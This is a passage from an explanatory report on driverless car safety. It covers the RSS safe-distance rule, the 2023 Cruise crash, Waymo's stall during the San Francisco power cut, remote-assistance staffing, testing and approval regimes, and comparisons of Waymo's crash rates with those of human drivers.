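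d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b_r. The front car brakes by at most b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

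Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Illustrative values are half a second for ρ, and 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b_r and b_f. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

A checker using this rule would accept a plan that kept the gap at 35 metres. If the gap fell to 29 metres, the rear car would have half a second to respond and would then have to brake at 5 metres per second squared or more until the gap was safe again.

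This provably prevents a rear-end collision. The front car brakes harder, so once it is slower than the rear car, it stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that the cars don't overlap at the end.

The proof holds only if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f, and the rear car can brake at b_r. If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking from 5 to 3 while the front car, on better tyres, can still manage 8, the safe gap doubles to about 59 metres. Assuming the worst about every other car isn't practical. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rule treats every vehicle ahead as stationary and requires 54 metres at 45 mph on a dry road, a gap that other drivers would keep filling. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, which makes sense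 because the values determine how much risk everyone on the road accepts in return for normal traffic flow.

The rule also assumes that the gap was safe to begin with. If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the car must brake, but the proof no longer rules out a crash. RSS also has a rule against reckless cutting in. The stated aim of RSS is that the car should never cause an accident, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. Other situations need their own proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, treats cars moving in the same direction and cars approaching each other as separate cases, and assumes that a car must stop before it changes gear.

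Most importantly, the formula depends on correct measurements. If the perception software misses a stationary lorry, the checker will approve a plan to drive into the lorry. This kind of checker can catch a planner's bad decisions, but not errors in the perception data they both use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object, but sensors that fail in the same fog aren't independent.

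### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause, and its analysis is part of the investigation that Cruise filed. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It attributed the second movement mainly to the system misidentifying where the car had hit her. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane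 after a side collision, but would have made an emergency stop if the software had recorded a frontal one.

The car was already in that lane, but its software rejected the position because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map. The software was also no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this point because it treated every unidentified object the car hit as a person.

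Another fallback ended the dragging. The woman's body impeded the car, the software detected that one wheel was not turning in sync with the others, and the car entered a degraded state and stopped. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over after a collision is often sensible. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) gives the purpose as reducing both safety risks and disruption, and a car that stops in traffic after every minor collision will cause further crashes. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the design. But when somebody may be under the car, moving becomes the most dangerous option. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. That is convincing for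 collisions with a person or an unidentified object, since a short wait barely inconveniences other drivers.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It reported that the car would have stayed still in the October crash with the update, but it didn't explain in the filing how the new software locates an impact.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, although according to NHTSA's consent order the company had supplied a video of the whole event that day. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for providing a false record and would pay a $500,000 fine.

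### The San Francisco power cut

Cruise's car should have waited for remote staff. Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city caused trouble by waiting for them.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and says that they worked in smaller power cuts.

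The figure of 7,000 shows that the cars could usually handle a dark junction, but how well the fleet coped is unclear because Waymo hasn't published how many cars got stuck or for how long. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not appear to have failed. That seems fair, although the software also generated the requests.

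The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. This made recovery harder because a car without a connection can't get an answer, however many staff are available. Some robotaxis made it harder still by blocking others. An analysis for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, argues that staff may have to free particular cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

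Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human confirmation, but it also removes a human check from some decisions.

### When a whole fleet needs help at once

Companies can afford a small remote staff because cars usually need help at different times. A power cut is a shared cause, which makes many cars need help together. The effect on staffing is easy to calculate:

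staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a fleet of 1,000 cars that each make one 30-second request an hour. The average number of staff busy is

1,000 × 1 × 30/3,600 ≈ 8.

If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the number becomes

1,000 × 12 × 30/3,600 = 100.

Suppose the company has 20 people on duty. On an ordinary day, if the requests are unrelated, all 20 will be busy less than 0.1% of the time, and the company will seem to have more than enough staff. During the power cut they can answer 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 25 minutes instead of every five. If a car can't move until it gets its answer, it spends about 20 of those 25 minutes waiting, so around 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

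Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 600 cars waiting. Letting staff answer many cars at once would be far more effective. For example, they could tell every car in a district to treat dark signals as four-way stops. The company could also stop accepting new trips as soon as requests rise sharply, while most cars can still reach a parking space.

Cars in a fleet can also fail together from an internal cause, because they run the same software and may depend on the same servers. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to a traffic police officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., that nobody was injured, and that the police suspected a system failure. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some cars stopped on overpasses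 and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The police statement doesn't identify what failed. Whatever the cause, passengers have no safe way to walk away from a car stopped in the lane of an elevated road.

Heavy traffic caused a smaller stoppage in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck near the Presidio, a large park, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. A stationary electric car still uses energy to run its computers, so a fallback plan needs to reserve enough battery to get the car off the road.

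### What companies disclose about remote assistance

In remote assistance, human staff respond to a driverless vehicle's requests from a distance without steering it. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, February 2026) reports about 70 such staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. If every request took 30 seconds, as in the illustration, 70 people could respond to each car about once every 21 minutes. Real capacity could be higher because some cars are always parked, or lower because some requests surely take longer.

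About half of these staff work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. A fleet-wide stoppage could therefore occupy this whole team while other staff were still free.

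The most useful figure would be how often the cars need help, but all seven companies that Senator Edward Markey asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to tell him. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, treats the refusals as a sign that the cars may be less autonomous than the companies claim. The refusals don't prove that, but without knowing the number of requests and how long each one takes, nobody outside a company can work out how large an emergency its staff could handle.

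The senator's office also criticises delays in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for staff abroad. When a stopped car needs advice, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters compared with minutes in a queue. Delay matters much more when a person drives the car remotely. Tesla told the senator that its staff can do this at up to 10 mph.

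Even when staff are free to confirm a decision, they can give wrong answers. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but according to the senator's office, an NTSB investigation found that one of them relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

Several companies told the senator that a car which can't reach its remote staff in time will typically pull over and stop. That works for one car with a bad connection. If a whole district loses its phone network, every car that needs help there will look for a stopping place at the same time, possibly on streets that fire engines need. After the power cut, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A reasonable first test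 would be to cut the connection to a few dozen cars at once on a closed site and count how many block the road.

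## Testing and approval before release

An acceptance criterion is a limit on how much failure is tolerable. For example, a team can cut the connection to a few dozen cars on a closed site and count how many block the road, but someone has to decide how many would be too many. Testing cannot prove that a car will never crash, so in practice a team stops testing when its results meet the criteria and new tests rarely reveal new kinds of failure. Someone with the authority to refuse release then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

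### How safe is safe enough?

The easiest criterion to explain is that the car should be safer than the average human driver. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Suppose careful driving makes up 90% of miles and leads to 1 injury crash per million miles, while impaired or distracted driving makes up the other 10% and leads to 11. The average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles.

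An automated car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles is safer than the average driver but 50% more dangerous than a careful one. A passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a sober taxi driver is therefore at greater risk in the automated car.

Britain has chosen a stricter comparison, with a "careful and competent" human driver. This is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies it to automated vehicles. The department's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it when an earlier government proposed it. Some people thought it was too low because machines don't get tired. Developers replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms.

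Guidance attached to UN Regulation 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, shows how a careful-driver standard can be made measurable. When another car cuts in, the guidance's hypothetical careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 to start braking and 0.6 more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash. An automated car with the same brakes that reacted in 0.2 seconds would need only about 11.5 metres. It could therefore meet the standard while performing well below its ability, which is a fair argument for a higher standard.

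The Law Commissions, which advised on the British law, also considered a standard based on a human driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident. This standard is strict about the car's own mistakes, but a car that obeyed every rule could meet it without ever braking for another driver's error.

"No unreasonable risk" requires reviewers to look at individual hazards as well as totals. Suppose a car has 0.8 crashes per million miles, fewer than even the careful drivers above, but often fails to stop for people in wheelchairs. Wheelchair users are too few to change the overall rate much, yet most people would call a known, repeatable danger to them unreasonable. The safety charity RoSPA warns that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, and Koopman and Widen argue that a good overall record doesn't excuse negligent driving or a shift of risk onto vulnerable people.

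The drawback is that "unreasonable" has no agreed meaning. California's permit rules use the term without defining it, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The criteria work better together, because comparing the system with careful drivers limits the total harm, while reviewing individual hazards catches problems that the total hides.

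### Scenario-based testing

Traffic deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive an impractical distance to show a low death rate. Teams therefore test the situations that lead to crashes, which they find in traffic law, crash reports, recorded driving and their own hazard analysis. Crash reports mostly describe human mistakes, so they contain few examples of situations that driving software handles badly.

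A scenario usually starts as a sentence, such as "a car cuts in on a freeway". Engineers then give each quantity a range, perhaps a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds, and pick exact values for each test. Five quantities with ten values each produce 100,000 tests. A team that takes its ranges from recorded driving may leave out a gap shorter than any it has recorded. The quantities also depend on one another. People cut in closer in slow traffic, so a program that picks speed and gap separately will generate many scenes that hardly ever happen.

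Teams can't test a real car in every combination of conditions, so they test a sample. Random sampling follows the frequencies of real traffic and mostly produces easy scenes. Search programs look for failures by adjusting the conditions in whatever direction makes the car perform worse. Pairwise testing covers every combination of any two conditions at least once. For 20 conditions that are each present or absent, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four combinations of every pair. But those tests can leave out up to half of the possible combinations of any three conditions, so they may miss a failure that occurs only in a particular combination of three.

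Coverage measures how much of the scenario list a team has tested, and the figure depends on what the team counts. Suppose a team has tested 95 of 100 scenario types, and the missing five occur in 0.1% of miles but cause 30% of deaths. Coverage is then 95% by type, 99.9% by distance and 70% by deaths. A team that reports only one of these figures should report coverage by deaths, although it is the hardest to estimate.

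On a test track, engineers can drive a real car at a foam vehicle or a dummy pedestrian. This tests the actual brakes, tyres and sensors, but each run takes time to set up. If the car passes all thirty runs of a scenario, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 10% of the time in that scenario. Track tests are therefore more useful for checking the simulator than for estimating failure rates, since the simulator can run the same scenario thousands of times overnight.

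### Checking the simulator and finding rare events

To check a simulator, engineers run the same scenarios on the track and on the computer and compare the results. Suppose they measure the gap left when the car stops behind an obstacle. Let b be the average amount by which the simulator overstates this gap, and s the typical spread of its errors around that average. A cautious team would count a simulated run as a pass only if

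simulated gap ≥ required gap + b + 2s.

If the required gap is 1 metre, b is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the car has to stop 2.3 metres short in simulation. If the errors follow a bell curve, this margin is large enough about 98% of the time.

The margin applies only to conditions like those on the track. The Volkswagen completed its route in simulated raindrops but failed in real ones, which shows how wrong a simulator's results can be outside those conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal for the new UN rules that would require manufacturers to document what each simulator covers and its limits.

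Even a good simulator wastes most of its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous scenes more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each crash counts with the weight

weight = how often the scene occurs in reality / how often it occurs in the simulation.

For example, suppose hard cut-ins make up 1 in 1,000 encounters with other cars, and the automated car crashes in 2% of them and nowhere else. The true rate is 1 crash in 50,000 encounters, so 10,000 ordinary simulated encounters would probably contain none. If the team makes half of the 10,000 encounters hard cut-ins, it should see about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

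100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

The typical error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million encounters to do as well, 500 times as many.

Importance sampling depends on knowing how common hard cut-ins are. If they are three times as common as the team thinks, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running more simulations won't correct the error. The method also can't find a danger that the simulator doesn't include.

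### Safety cases and UL 4600

Developers need to explain why their test results are enough. A safety case does this by linking claims about the system to evidence through arguments. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case must address. It lists many things that developers tend to forget and requires independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate. Koopman wrote much of the original draft.

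To support the claim that the freeway taxi from earlier never drives into a closed lane, a developer might argue that the car recognises a closure at least 170 metres away and can stop from 65 mph within 155 metres, so it can stop in time even when traffic prevents a lane change. That argument depends on three smaller claims, shown here with invented evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Where to look for counter-evidence |
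|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a closure at least 170 metres away | 3,000 randomly chosen closures, with no misses | Records of late braking near roadworks, closures with unusual markings |
| It never plans a path into a lane it knows is closed | 100,000 simulated closures and 200 track runs | Simulations in which traffic blocks every open lane |
| It stops within 155 metres | Braking tests on a wet track | Worn tyres, steep hills, a full load of passengers |

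The evidence for recognition looks strong, but it can't rule out a miss rate of just under 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 500 road closures a day would miss about one every two days. The team would need more data or a second safeguard, such as a feed of planned roadworks.

UL 4600 requires developers to look for counter-evidence because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect successes. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 it caught fire in the air and broke up, killing 14 people. The official review found a widespread assumption that the aircraft must be safe because the type had flown for 30 years.

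For the taxi, a search of fleet records might find a case like that of the Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. If all 3,000 closures in the evidence had cones, they would not show how the taxi handles a closure marked only by a sign. The team would then have to improve the software, or narrow the claim to closures with cones and keep the taxi away from all others.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

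Waymo has published an unusual amount about its release decisions. A 2020 paper by Webb and colleagues described separate evidence for the hardware, the driving behaviour and how the company runs its fleet. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues explained how Waymo organises this evidence as a safety case. A 2025 paper set out criteria for approving new software, including cybersecurity, collision-avoidance tests, predicted crash risk and how often the cars obstruct traffic. Reviewers weigh the results and approve or refuse the release.

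For the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo built a model of an ideal driver, called NIEON, who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Engineers put this model and Waymo's software into the same simulated emergencies. In reconstructions of fatal Arizona crashes, which Waymo published in 2022, the ideal driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes that another road user had started, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The sample was small, so the difference may be only a couple of crashes. According to the UK consultation document, an ideal driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions. But careful drivers also prevent emergencies, for example by slowing down near a school, and a test that begins with the emergency does not measure this.

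Koopman and Widen's objection to overall risk figures applies to Waymo's predicted crash risk, which is only one of the criteria in its readiness method. Koopman's criticism of how Waymo managed its fleet during the San Francisco power cut is more direct, because the method is supposed to cover fleet management.

A more basic problem is that Waymo sets its own thresholds and hasn't published them. Outsiders can check whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether a particular release met them. The software that drove a car into floodwater in San Antonio had presumably passed a review. That failure doesn't show that the method is worthless, because reviews may have stopped other bad releases that outsiders don't know about.

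### Who approves what

An outside authority can check a company's decision before release, though how much it checks varies a great deal from place to place.

| Place | Who decides | What the company must provide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer | Its own certification that the vehicle meets equipment standards | In force, with several standards under revision |
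| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Test miles and a description of a safety case | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in later |
| Countries applying UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | An audited safety management system, a safety case and test results | Not yet in force |
| Great Britain | Secretary of State for Transport | Type approval and proof that the car can drive itself safely and legally | Act passed in 2024, authorisation scheme unfinished |

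US federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and mirrors but contain no driving test for software. NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit safety assessments, but as Covington notes, these are voluntary and the agency doesn't approve them. According to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the agency is collecting comments from July 2026 to July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and roadworks.

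States fill part of the gap. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's current rules on 28 April. They require an ordinary driverless car to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. A car that completes 50,000 miles without a crash probably has a crash rate below 1 in 17,000 miles, but that limit is far too loose for a comparison with human drivers, so the requirement is better at exposing frequent faults than at measuring safety.

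The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence that the cars are safe. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, it must cover faults, hazards that arise without a fault, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations, and the department can ask outside experts to review it. A company that changes the conditions in which its cars operate must update the safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive another 25,000 test miles. It must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside their stated conditions.

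Companies must describe how their evidence supports the case, but they don't have to submit all of it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, and that no single safety standard exists for these systems. Both points are true, but a reviewer who reads only the company's description will struggle to find counter-evidence the company missed. The department also stopped collecting reports of every takeover by a test driver, because many were routine precautions. It now asks for reports of system failures, which should be more informative, and the change gives companies less reason to discourage test drivers from taking over as a precaution.

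The UN approach relies on type approval before sale. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved rules that require driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 185, the version for countries that use type approval, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

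A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries including the United States, but it doesn't change US law by itself. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no finite set of tests could confirm. Approval will depend heavily on how well each authority can judge a safety case.

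Officials are still working out how to do that. In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the careful-driver standard, either with a reference driver or by assessing behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). In October, Japan asked for work on cars that run on one large AI model, because investigators may be unable to trace the cause of a crash inside the model. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

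Britain will use the UN rules for type approval and add its own authorisation. Its Act requires automated cars to match careful and competent drivers and to make the roads safer overall. The government's draft safety principles describe the standard in terms of behaviours that examiners can test before any crash data exist, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027. A pilot programme began in May 2026, but the full scheme for authorising cars isn't running yet.

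### The Cybercab query

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla had certified that it met every applicable federal standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine Tesla's data and process, including how far the company relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car.

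The brake standard states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", but the Cybercab has no obvious foot control. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to be answered under oath. It also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Removing those controls afterwards could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

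Tesla could reasonably argue that a brake pedal does nothing for safety in a car without a driver. NHTSA partly agrees, since it is rewriting its standards on brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment, but it insists that the existing ones apply until it finishes. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks the usual controls, petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July. Zoox had to wait for that decision, while Tesla could start service before answering NHTSA's questions.

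Self-certification therefore leaves much of the checking until after the cars are on the road. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a violation, but passengers will have been riding in the cars by then. The query also concerns equipment rather than driving, so a finding in Tesla's favour wouldn't show that the software can handle a lane closure.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla responded, but the public version of its answer is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. As of early December, NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision, and outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla found a way to meet the brake standard or decided that it didn't apply.

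## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Once driverless cars are carrying passengers, researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The comparison works fairly well for minor crashes, which are common, and poorly for deaths, which are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has some kind of event, such as a fatal crash, at random and at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of no event in n miles is

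P(no event) = e^(−λn).

If the fleet drives n miles without an event, λ is probably not very high. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3 million miles without an event, a tester can be 95% confident that the event rate is below 1 per million miles. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three.

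In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't demonstrate safety on deaths by test-driving before release.

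Software updates make this harder, because the formula works only if the rate stays the same, and an update can change it. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million driverless miles by the end of March and 271 million by the end of June, or about 17 million a month. If a software version stayed in use for one month and nobody died, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate.

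Waymo therefore adds up the miles from all its versions, as researchers often do with other safety technology. The total gives the fleet's average record, but a bad update changes it only slowly. If the injury crash rate had doubled between April and June, an overall reduction of 82% would have fallen only to about 79%.

### Waymo's figures

In September 2026 Waymo published results for 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates in Waymo's dataset are per million miles.

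| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. The reduction is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. It is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

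The 95% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. Because of chance variation, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would reduce the figure to 90%.

### How the human benchmark works

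Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because an average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with a city's rate of crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

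They then adjust for place. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and a taxi fleet drives a lot in busy districts. The benchmark is

benchmark = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate there).

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a fleet of driverless taxis does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of driving. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate slightly above the city average but 38% below that benchmark.

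The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. A federal study estimated that these make up about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. This raises the benchmark by 47%, a large change to base on a national estimate when reporting habits differ between cities. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo doesn't adjust for unreported airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons may understate the difference.

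The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so a fleet that works many late hours would look somewhat worse than it should.

### The Insurance Institute study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor ones from the driverless total rather than adding crashes to the human total. US companies have to report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, and until June 2025 this included even the slightest contact. The researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company branding on the car.

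The study started with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation on. It classified 159 of these as crashes that people would have reported or might have reported, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The uncertainty range for that reduction is 60% to 75%.

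| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result depends heavily on chance because there were so few crashes. Waymo had 2, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

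Waymo's rate in San Francisco was a little higher than in Phoenix, but the main difference is that the human rate was unusually low. Waymo (2025) says that California's police data systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. That can't be the whole reason, because Los Angeles, also in California, has a human rate of 4.01. Another likely reason is that the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. The lower police threshold for reporting damage in Phoenix, $300 compared with $1,000 in California, probably raises the human rate there.

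The gap between the cities nearly disappears for injury crashes, which depend less on these thresholds. Waymo's injury crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 81% in Phoenix, 77% in Los Angeles and 76% in San Francisco. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how police record minor crashes rather than how well the cars drive.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71, which includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the lower one. The second comparison is biased against Waymo, because its rate includes every alleged injury while the benchmark includes only those the police recorded.

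### What the results say about new cities

A lower crash rate in several cities is better evidence of robustness than the same result in one, because the software has handled different streets and drivers. But it doesn't guarantee the same rate in the next city. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

The early record in a new city is also too short to support firm conclusions. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had none about 15% of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the human rate. The same result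 in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes there. The evidence from Austin has also become stronger, with Waymo's injury crash rate 84% below its benchmark after 21 million miles.

More miles in the same cities can't fully show how the cars will perform in a new one. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the Waymo and human figures include little or no driving in it. If a company expands to a snowy city, its earlier record is weak evidence of how its cars will handle ice.

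### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

Public reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo, and in all three another driver apparently started the crash.

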